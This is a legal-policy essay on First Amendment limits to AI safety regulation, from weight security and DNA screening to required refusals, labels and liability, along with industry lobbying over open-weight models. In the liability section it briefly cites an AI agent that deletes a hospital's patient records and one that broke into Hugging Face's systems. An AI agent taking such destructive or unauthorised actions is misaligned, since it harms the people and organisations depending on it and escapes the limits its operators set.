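In March 1966 David O'Brien and three other men burned their draft cards outside a South Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime to destroy a draft card the year before, and a few members had said that they wanted to silence protesters. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, by seven votes to one, as MTSU's *United States v. O'Brien* recounts. Chief Justice Warren wrote that a law regulating conduct may also limit expression if it meets four conditions:

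- the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
- it serves an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it limits expression no more than the interest requires.

The cards helped officials run the draft, and O'Brien would have caused the same trouble by shredding his in private. The third condition is often decisive. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court refused to apply the test to a ban on flag desecration because Texas objected to the message.

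The Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) concerned an adult bookshop in New York State where an undercover deputy saw customers having sex and was offered sex for money at least four times. State law let a court close the building for a year. The owners objected that they could no longer sell books there, but the Court held that *O'Brien* did not apply because the sexual activity, unlike O'Brien's draft-card burning, expressed nothing. The Court pointed out that prison also stops a thief from speaking in public places, and nobody concludes from this that theft laws need First Amendment review.

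Under *Arcara*, a court reviews such a law only if the penalized conduct is significantly expressive or the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. The Supreme Court added that the owners might have had a claim if they had shown that officials used the health law as a pretext for suppressing books.

Some speech loses protection because it is part of a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union in Kansas City picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers. The company lost 85 per cent of its business, according to MTSU's *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co*, but giving in would have broken a state law against restraint of trade. The Court upheld an order against the picketing, although it was peaceful. Dixon, in *Speech Integral to Criminal Conduct*, considers this exception much broader than the others. It is also poorly defined.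 The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* notes that the Court did not cite *Giboney* between 1991 and 2005, then began to revive it in 2006.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that the hazardous abilities covered by SB 1047 would almost certainly fall under the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct or the one for help to foreign terrorists. That now looks too confident, because the Supreme Court majority in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the talk-therapy case, required a close causal connection between the speech and some "separately unlawful conduct". A programmer who writes ransomware for a gang meets that requirement, but a legislature can't satisfy it by making it a crime to publish a recipe and then calling the recipe integral to that crime.

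### Two cases about information and national security

The Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* is the best precedent for a developer who wants to argue that the First Amendment applies to a commercial rule. Pharmacies' records show which doctors prescribe which drugs. Data companies bought these records and supplied them to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records or letting anyone use them for marketing without the doctor's consent, but still allowed researchers and others to obtain them.

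Vermont argued that it was regulating a commodity, and another court had compared such records to beef jerky. The Supreme Court ruled against the state, six to three. The majority wrote that creating and sharing information is speech, but said it did not need to decide whether these records might be an exception. Even if the records were only a commodity, it reasoned, the law resembled a ban on selling ink to trade magazines, because it kept a useful material from speakers whose message the state disliked. Berin Szoka of TechFreedom said the Court had "unequivocally" treated information as speech (Szoka, in *Szoka Statement on Supreme Court's Sorrell v. IMS*). This fairly describes the opinion's language but goes further than the result required.

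A developer could argue that weights are information too. *Sorrell* would help most against a law that denied weights to some people, but not others, because of what they wanted to say. The Supreme Court indicated that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had banned nearly all disclosure, with only a few well-justified exceptions. It also repeated that laws on commerce may burden speech incidentally. For instance, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

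In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app, which had 170 million American users, or lose access to the US market. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, regardless of what anyone posted on the app. The government did not have to show that China had already obtained data through ByteDance, only to make a reasonable prediction based on substantial evidence.

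Congress had also worried that China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The majority didn't rely on that concern, because it found that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. Justice Gorsuch was glad that the Court hadn't endorsed the concern about manipulation, since what some people call covert manipulation others would call "editorial discretion". He also doubted that the law was content-neutral. Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied.

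The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, but it helps legislators working on AI in two ways. First, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to single out one company because of a special characteristic, its exposure to a foreign adversary. Frontier developers also have a special characteristic, since their model weights are unusually valuable to thieves. That helps to answer the objection that a security law for these developers singles out people who make expressive products. Second, a measure is easier to defend if its sponsors build a record about theft or sabotage and avoid complaints about what chatbots say.

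### Measures with little exposure

Free-speech objections don't apply to requirements that developers protect model weights from theft. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to take reasonable cybersecurity precautions. Stealing a model isn't taking part in public debate, and a duty to prevent the theft is like a fire code. But a statute that required developers to keep weights secret even when they wanted to publish them would be a ban on publication.

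**Chip export controls.** The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Mark and Scher treat a model's hardware as outside the First Amendment. Someone has to install the chips, train a model and offer it to users before any speech occurs. In the TikTok case, the majority thought that such intermediate steps might affect whether the Amendment applies.

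**Reporting computing clusters.** President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report the location and power of very large computing clusters. These reports are literally compelled speech, but they contain facts about machinery and go to a regulator, like the investment holdings in *Full Value Advisors*.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the commerce secretary to write rules for this screening. Providers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The requirement would apply to every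 provider selling to US customers and would include audits and simulated attempts to slip orders past the checks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

A genetic sequence is information, and scientists publish sequences all the time. The bill would apply only when someone asks a company to turn one into a molecule. It would therefore address some of the same danger as a law on chatbot answers, without requiring anyone to decide whether those answers are speech.

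SB 53's whistleblower protections forbid developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. They restrict retaliation and expand what people can safely say, so free-speech advocates would have little reason to oppose them. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, published in April 2025, Weil, Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, recommended that such laws cover reports of serious risks even when a company has broken no law. They opposed limiting protection to reports that a company breached its own policies, because a company could then reduce its exposure by having weak policies.

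**Purchasing terms.** Federal agencies already buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that sets security standards, and a company that doesn't want to meet them needn't sell to the government. An agency could require similar protection for models. It would face free-speech objections if it used contracts to control what a company says elsewhere or, as in Anthropic's case, to punish criticism.

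Free-speech objections leave bans on false safety claims untouched, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising without any new AI law. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its advertised "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer. A ban would still need to protect opinions about AI risk, as SB 53 does for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

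### Measures in the middle

An annual audit like the one Illinois requires mostly regulates conduct, apart from the summary the developer must publish. The requirement would be more open to a free-speech challenge if the auditor had to decide whether a model's answers were misleading or harmful, because the state would then be using a private company to judge speech.

Cloud companies could be required to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech, notably in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), where a woman had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on computing has little in common with her, but someone renting a single chip overnight to make an unsigned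 political cartoon has more. Whether the rule can withstand a free-speech objection therefore depends largely on how much computing power triggers it.

The final SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model before release but not to get an official's approval. Such a requirement is more open to free-speech objections if the tests concern the ideas a model expresses. A test for whether the model gives children upsetting ideas would raise the same problem as the reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, but checking whether it can copy itself to another server is an engineering exercise.

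A limit on training compute is further from speech than a limit on outputs but closer than a limit on chip exports, because it applies to the act of making a model. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* uses *Unsupervised*, an AI artwork, to raise the question. An artist who needs a computer to make a picture can reasonably argue that a ban on the computation is a ban on the picture. This argument gets weaker as the limit rises, because no artist needs a frontier training run to make a picture, and a limit that only a few companies could ever reach would not restrict almost anyone else's expression.

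### Measures with high exposure

A ban on publishing model weights restricts sharing, and researchers have the best claim that what they share is speech. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology from China, which would apparently have covered downloading a Chinese open-weight model. The government could defend a ban on a Chinese chatbot app by citing the TikTok case, if the app sends users' data to China. It would struggle to make that argument about weights running on an offline laptop. To ban those weights, it would need another reason, such as hidden flaws in the model, and evidence for it.

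Laws that require chatbots to refuse certain requests restrict answers because of their content. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for preventing material that encourages suicide or self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved a broader chatbot bill, the GUARD Act. The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* objects that the bill's access limits, design rules and disclosures interfere with developers' editorial decisions and users' right to receive lawful expression. Both measures are much easier to justify for children in danger than for adults asking about chemistry, but in either case a challenger would begin by arguing that the state has decided what a chatbot may not tell people.

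Content labels also belong in this group, though some are much more open to free-speech objections than others. California's SB 942, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio. A marker that only software can detect has little effect on a picture's message, but a visible label can ruin it. Another California law, on deceptive election content, required labels on parodies in type so large that the label would have filled the screen on the videos of a satirist who challenged the law. A federal court ruled against the law, and FIRE welcomed the ruling.

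### When does liability burden speech?

Surgeons, lift manufacturers and people who burn leaves in the garden all have a duty to take reasonable care. Weil and colleagues think liability is a good fit for AI because it still works when nobody knows which precautions are best. They warn against safe harbours, which shield a company from lawsuits if it follows approved steps, because lawmakers might approve steps that turn out not to help.

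FIRE objects that liability belongs to the person who misuses a tool. FIRE is right that a lawsuit can burden speech as much as a statute. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury had awarded millions of dollars to the father of a dead marine after church members picketed near the funeral with hateful signs. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred the award.

A practical way to sort the cases is by whether the harm depended on a person reading what the model wrote and deciding to act on it. Suppose a company's AI agent is told to free up storage space and deletes a hospital's patient records. The harm didn't depend on persuading or informing anyone. The hospital's lawyers can argue about access permissions and missing backups, and it hardly matters whether a chatbot's words are speech. The same goes for the agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commands passed between two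 machines may look like text, as a lift controller's output can, but that alone doesn't make them speech.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man how to make a poison and he uses it on his wife. The harm came through his understanding of the answer, and her family would be asking a jury to hold the developer responsible for accurate information. The developer would rely on the mushroom-book case and on users' right to read. A design claim like the one that survived in *Garcia* would be little help to the family, because the answer itself is dangerous.

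The state may punish phishing as fraud even though a phishing email works only because the victim reads it, so text that causes harm through a human reader isn't always protected. Code that a chatbot writes and a user runs lies somewhere between the storage agent and the poison recipe. If the code wipes a disk, *Corley* suggests that a court would look mainly at what the code does.

This means that the same statute can be vulnerable to a free-speech objection in one lawsuit but not in another. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court illustrated this with *Cohen v. California* (1971). California had used a general law against disturbing the peace, which usually applied to conduct such as brawling, against a man whose only offence was wearing a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan. As applied to him, the law regulated speech. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue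 over defective AI systems as they sue over other products. A court could apply it to the hospital case with little constitutional difficulty and still refuse to apply it to the poisoning case.

In *Chiles*, Colorado compared its therapy ban to malpractice suits. The justices rejected the comparison because a malpractice patient must prove an injury and show that a breach of duty caused it. Those requirements leave some breathing room for speech. An AI liability law that keeps them is safer from a free-speech challenge than one that fines a developer whenever its model gives a risky answer, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is also closer to the narrow, conduct-based rules that FIRE prefers.

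### Objections that have nothing to do with speech

A measure that carries little First Amendment risk may still be unlawful on other grounds, or unwise. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Cloud companies could make the same Fourth Amendment argument about customer records. In 2025, Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which requires its government to show a compelling interest and narrow tailoring before it restricts lawful private computing. A training limit that survived a First Amendment challenge could still fail under Montana law.

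The problems with thresholds are more ordinary. Weil and colleagues consider training compute a good first filter because it is clear and hard to dodge, but they expect any fixed threshold to become outdated. They suggest reviewing the threshold regularly and also testing what models can do.

The table ranks each measure by how seriously a free-speech challenge would threaten it. The rankings assume that the drafters don't target particular opinions.

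| Measure | Real law or bill | Exposure | Main reason | Other likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Low | Stops theft | Cost |
| Chip export controls | Federal rules since 2022 | Low | Restricts hardware | Lost sales, smuggling |
| Cluster reporting | 2023 executive order (revoked) | Low | Facts about machinery | Trade secrets |
| DNA screening | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Low | Applies to making molecules | Customers' confidentiality |
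| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Low | Restricts retaliation | Leaks of trade secrets |
| Purchasing terms | FedRAMP | Low | Government chooses what it buys | Fewer suppliers |
| Ban on false safety claims | SB 53, federal consumer law | Low | Misleading commercial speech | Vagueness |
| Liability for an agent's actions | AI LEAD Act (bill) | Low | Harm needs no reader | Proving fault |
| Audits | Illinois law | Middle | Published summary is speech | Cost, few auditors |
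| Cloud customer identification | 2024 Commerce proposal | Middle | Anonymous expression | Privacy |
| Internal testing | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Middle | Some tests judge content | Delay |
| Limit on training compute | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Middle | Restricts making an expressive tool | Blunt threshold |
| Liability for information | AI LEAD Act (bill) | High | Penalises what users read | Proving causation |
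| Ban on publishing weights | Hawley's China bill | High | Stops researchers sharing | Hard to enforce |
| Required refusals | SB 243 | High | Depends on content | Overblocking |
| Content labels | SB 942 | High, less for hidden markers | Compels speech | Easy to remove |

### What would the low-exposure measures miss?

Suppose a laboratory buys its chips lawfully, reports its cluster, guards its weights well, treats whistleblowers properly and advertises truthfully. Then it posts the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. It has obeyed all the rules that apply to it and have little exposure to free-speech objections, yet anyone can now strip out the model's safeguards and run it at home. The duty to secure the weights has become pointless because anyone can download them. Regulators won't find the model's users through reports on large clusters either, since running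 a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a policy that relies on liability or incident reports takes effect too late. The threat of a lawsuit may make a rich company more careful, but it won't deter an anonymous group or a small laboratory with nothing to lose. A victim would also have to show that the original developer was to blame for what a stranger did with an altered copy.

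Free-speech objections leave DNA screening untouched. It works the same way whether a customer got the instructions from a textbook or from a model, open or closed, domestic or foreign. But it only helps against attacks that require ordering DNA, and hackers don't have to pass any similar check, so defenders would have to fix the flaws in their own software before attackers with the same model found them.

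Salib argues that effective safety rules must limit what AI systems can "say", as a matter of "technical necessity". This is a little too strong for biology, where DNA screening is a safety measure that doesn't limit what AI systems say. His argument is stronger for open-weight models that can hack, since the remaining options are to control their release or prevent their training.

A limit on training compute carries less risk in court than a ban on publishing model weights, so lawmakers might be tempted to choose it. But it could leave people with less freedom than the ban would, because it would also stop companies from building models they meant to keep on their own servers, including harmless ones.

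Weil and colleagues suggest a narrower approach that would generally exempt open-source developers. They think the open models available in 2025 clearly did more good than harm. Under their approach, the state could restrict a release only after showing that open models materially increase a specific risk, that milder rules wouldn't control it well enough, and that the restriction is narrow. Those conditions are close to strict scrutiny, so a legislature that followed them would already have much of its defence if a court later held that model weights are speech.

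A ban on open-weight models would still be difficult to enforce, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether it could be implemented at all. An American law can't stop a foreign company from posting its weights on a foreign website, where Americans could download them within hours. Even if the courts allowed a ban, the country would need DNA screening and better network defences to protect against the models it couldn't keep out.

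## How closely do these arguments match the tech industry's lobbying?

In July 2026, technology companies opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models that the Trump administration was considering, but they did not mention free speech. The industry had used the First Amendment to argue against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The largest companies and the main civil-liberties groups have mostly been on opposite sides of the preemption debate.

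### The open-weight letters

*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and two senior officials on 22 July, asking for targeted safeguards rather than a broad ban. They warned that such a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had impressed American developers shortly before the letter.

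Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release, but thought that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

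Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. EFF, FIRE and the ACLU are not on the list, but their absence means little because nearly all the signatories are companies.

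A First Amendment argument would have been easy to make. An American who downloads a Chinese model receives information from abroad, much as Corliss Lamont did when he ordered the *Peking Review*. The signatories may have left the argument out because they were writing to officials who worried about losing to China and were more likely to care about competition. The omission shows that the companies could oppose restrictions on open models for reasons unrelated to speech, but not that they rejected the First Amendment argument, since EFF had also left it out of its letter on SB 1047. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, for example, gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

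Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses, he argued, would protect US AI companies from competition but do nothing about hostile governments or criminals. He asked for three other measures:

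- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- deterring industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and competition. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the reverse, because a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence could take years.

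Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, criticized Anthropic's position in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The rest of his headline said the company just wanted to ban everything that makes them good. He noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it has a commercial interest in burdens on companies that do. That is a fair reason to examine its proposals carefully, but the testing rule would cover Anthropic's own models too, and Amodei spoke well of proposals that would exempt start-ups' and universities' less capable models.

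Of Amodei's three measures, the testing rule matters most for free speech. If a developer could not publish weights until the government was satisfied with the test results, the rule would raise the same prior-restraint problem as other licensing schemes. Neither he nor the signatories discussed this.

### What companies said about state safety bills

Trade groups were more willing to use the First Amendment against SB 1047. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", by which it meant code. It put this argument last, after complaints about costs for start-ups, vague duties and the threat of perjury charges.

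The argument was also careless. Chamber of Progress cited *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* to support its claim that programming language is protected speech. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet and *Brown* concerned violent content in video games, so *Junger* would have been a better authority.

When the bill passed in August 2024, the group and its allies asked Governor Newsom to veto it. Chamber of Progress' *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) lists NetChoice, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, among the signatories. In its own statement that day, Chamber of Progress complained about "science fiction fantasies" and economic damage, not about speech.

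R Street Institute's earlier *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, sent to legislators, also contains no First Amendment claim. The coalition objected to the cost of compliance, liability for other people's misuse and the likely effect on open-source AI. It also thought the bill's threshold, which combined computing operations with a cost of $100 million, would treat competitors unequally. Because computing gets cheaper, a rival might train a comparable model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the rules. In its letter opposing the bill that August, OpenAI mainly argued that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models.

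The fullest free-speech argument from the pro-industry side came from a think tank, the Abundance Institute, which in March 2024 answered the same Commerce Department inquiry as CDT. *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024) compares weights to object code because both communicate information to a computer. It relies on Judge Patel's remark in *Bernstein* that the roll of a player piano is protected even though it only directs a machine. The comparison overlooks that a composer wrote the music on the roll, whereas nobody writes a model's weights.

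Chilson and Whitehair went further than CDT. They extended the speech interest to websites that host models, companies that rent out the computing power to run them, and developers who build on them. They also argued that strict scrutiny should apply to any requirement that developers make a model answer in "government-preferred ways" before releasing it. A rule requiring models to refuse questions about nerve agents would be one such requirement.

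The industry divided over later bills. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had already made equivalent commitments to federal or European authorities. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month. Lawyers at a16z argued that many state AI bills violated the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state may burden trade with the rest of the country. NetChoice argued that the RAISE Act compelled speech, an argument EFF and FIRE had not made against either law.

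### Preemption

Companies have lobbied for preemption far more consistently than they have raised free-speech objections. In early 2025 Meta, Google and OpenAI asked the new administration to block state AI laws, according to *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*. The House passed a ten-year ban on such laws that May, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. Supporters then tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out, according to Briefly's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*.

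On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list especially burdensome state AI laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list.

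The order put financial pressure on states before any judge had ruled. It gave developers no new rights, because a state law that violates the First Amendment is already unenforceable. When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, it left the free-speech claims to xAI.

The order also divided the President's supporters. Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed a split between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists in Trump's own movement.

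EFF, the ACLU and CDT all opposed the ten-year ban. This was consistent with their objections to particular state bills, because the First Amendment invalidates only laws that violate it. Preemption would also block valid laws, such as requirements to protect model weights from theft or report serious incidents. Preemption is therefore much more valuable to a company that simply wants fewer rules, and much harder for a group concerned only with speech to justify.

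FIRE's position is less clear-cut. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, the White House was already negotiating over preemption when the draft Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* quotes FIRE's warning that the deal would reportedly pair preemption with "a sweeping package of federal restrictions on online speech". The package could include age checks, the Kids Online Safety Act (which would make platforms protect minors from various harms) and the NO FAKES Act (which would restrict digital copies of people's voices and faces). FIRE's John Coleman called the trade "a bad deal for free speech online".

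FIRE objected to the terms attached to preemption, not to preemption itself. The burden of those terms would have fallen partly on technology companies, and NetChoice has its own objections to the Kids Online Safety Act. Still, an AI developer without a social network might have gladly accepted the deal that FIRE opposed.

### Did investors change their minds about government control?

Some venture capitalists have long described AI regulation as censorship. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, published a manifesto urging readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI (Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). A year later, on a podcast where he and his partner Ben Horowitz explained why they were backing Donald Trump, Andreessen read out a Republican promise to repeal President Biden's AI order and support development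 "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Horowitz said it sounded like a good plan.

Then the Trump administration cut off Fable and Mythos. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) accused some pro-Trump investors of cheering an act far more drastic than anything Biden had attempted, and called others "conspicuously quiet". Two weeks later, he wrote in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that he could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump.

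David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, gave the most direct answer when he argued that Fable was simply Mythos with guardrails, so the public would gain access to dangerous hacking abilities if the guardrails failed. He also said that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation (quoted in mjtsai, 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*).

Andreessen's public comments addressed the order less directly. Coinlive described a satirical post in which he mocked the case for regulating AI but drew no conclusion. On 29 June, a16z published a conversation in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). According to the summary, Andreessen warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress come from regulation, policy choices and limits on infrastructure.

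Masnick argued that investors care mostly about access. He quoted Jason Calacanis, another investor, who said businesspeople had turned against Biden because he "didn't return their calls" and that they prefer a president they can bargain with. But Calacanis was talking about tariffs as much as AI, and said he was explaining other people's attitude rather than his own, so his remarks are poor evidence of what Andreessen or Horowitz thought about the June order.

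The podcast that Masnick quoted allows a more charitable reading. In it, Horowitz said in 2024 that the government should regulate when "things start happening that do need regulation", instead of anticipating problems. An investor could argue that a model with serious hacking abilities and a broken safeguard met that condition. That would justify some intervention, but not an order without a published standard or a deadline. It would also be an odd argument from someone who had warned about officials controlling ideas.

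Sacks has the same difficulty. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices, which are known for being slow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He could argue that an emergency order about one flaw is less intrusive than a permanent agency that checks every model. But a driver can at least find out what the test requires, while Anthropic spent more than two weeks negotiating over unpublished requirements.

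Other opponents of AI regulation did not change sides. Adam Thierer of R Street, who had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, thought Anthropic had invited trouble by asking for federal controls, but Brown reports that he still called the order "truly outrageous". Neil Chilson, who co-wrote the Abundance Institute's comment, also criticised approval without standards.

### Principle, money or convenience?

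Thierer and Chilson's record is good evidence that some of the overlap comes from shared principles. They made similar arguments under a Democratic and a Republican president, even when the Republican targeted a company whose lobbying they disliked.

In April 2026, the R Street Institute published *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, an essay by Thierer and FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff. They argued that laws against algorithmic discrimination push developers to train models around the government's idea of fairness. They thought that China makes its models less trustworthy by forcing them to evade political subjects, and that the United States risked copying part of that mistake. They also told conservatives not to answer biased models by building "a right-coded censorship machine". A lobbyist seeking favours from the Trump administration would have had little reason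 to include that advice.

FIRE and EFF, both civil-liberties groups, have also defended Anthropic in court, although it has lobbied for more regulation than any other large developer has. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, joined their March brief. The three groups' reasons for filing it seem to have had little to do with reducing safety rules.

Funding explains less than critics sometimes suggest. The largest disclosed sums have gone into elections:

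- a16z helped launch a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, with $100 million to promote its views on AI, according to Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for a watchdog that is critical of the firm;
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026);
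- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These donations show what the donors want from politicians. Miller (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* that John O'Farrell, a former insider who was a16z's first general partner, objected to the donations, saying the firm and other investors were paying to defeat candidates who want stricter AI rules. But the donations can't show why EFF or FIRE holds its views on the First Amendment, because the money went to political committees and not to either group.

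Other links to the industry are closer. Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress, which says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Even if so, partners would probably leave a group that regularly opposed their interests. CDT publishes the names of its larger donors, which have included Google, Meta and Microsoft. EFF gets most of its money from individuals.

Companies tend to give to groups whose views they already like, so a donation may result from agreement rather than cause it. A better test is whether a group still opposes a policy it dislikes when its donors want it. CDT campaigned against blocking state AI laws, even though its donors Google and Meta asked the government to block them. That is hard to explain if the donors were dictating its policy.

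The test can miss subtler influence. A grant may pay for three lawyers to work on compelled speech and none to work on biological weapons, without anyone telling the lawyers what to conclude. American non-profits generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so a group that discloses no industry money may still receive some.

Convenience best explains much of the lobbying by companies and trade groups, which have opposed safety laws on whatever grounds seemed likely to work, such as cost, competition with China, the Commerce Clause or free speech. This isn't improper, because lobbyists and lawyers are supposed to find arguments that help their clients. But a legislator can learn little about the strength of the constitutional objection from a company's enthusiasm for the First Amendment, and can learn more from people who raise the same objection when it loses them allies.

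### The criticism of business speech claims

Legal scholars worried about businesses using the First Amendment to fight regulation long before the dispute over AI. They often compare this use of the amendment to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to 60 hours of work a week. The justices thought the law interfered with bakers' freedom to make contracts. Judges used similar reasoning against many economic laws for about three decades, and the case came to stand for courts replacing legislators' judgment with their own.

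John Coates of Harvard Law School argued in *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (2015) that businesses were increasingly displacing individuals as the direct beneficiaries of First Amendment rulings. Almost every business uses words and data. If courts treat rules about either as restrictions on speech, a company can challenge rules on financial reporting, drug labels or privacy, and voters may be unable to regulate much of the economy. Justice Breyer gave a similar warning in his dissent in *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescription records.

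AI companies could especially benefit from such rulings, because a language model takes in words and produces words. If that alone triggered strict scrutiny, a company could gain extra protection for a medical or financial service just by adding a chatbot to it.

Justice Kennedy, who wrote for the majority in *Sorrell*, agreed that the Constitution doesn't enact any particular economic theory, but replied that it "does enact the First Amendment". A court that ignored a valid speech claim because a business made it would also be departing from the text. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court let companies spend money on a referendum campaign because the value of speech to the public doesn't depend on who is speaking.

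Many important free-speech precedents benefited somebody with money at stake. Software companies wanted the encryption export rules relaxed in the 1990s because they were losing foreign customers, but that didn't make Judge Patel wrong about Bernstein's source code. The same principle applies to critics of the industry's arguments. Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that publishing weights is generally protected, is now on leave from his university and working at Anthropic, according to his Lawfare biography. His current job doesn't make the padlock argument he published in 2024 any better or worse.

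This reply is right about legal arguments, which anyone can check against the cases, but it is much less convincing about facts. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, a court may have to decide whether a safety test would take two weeks or six months, or whether a developer could remove one dangerous ability without damaging the rest of its model. The developer knows the most about these questions and has the most to gain from exaggerating. A judge should ask for its internal records and for evidence from outside engineers, just as she should ask officials to support their predictions of catastrophe.
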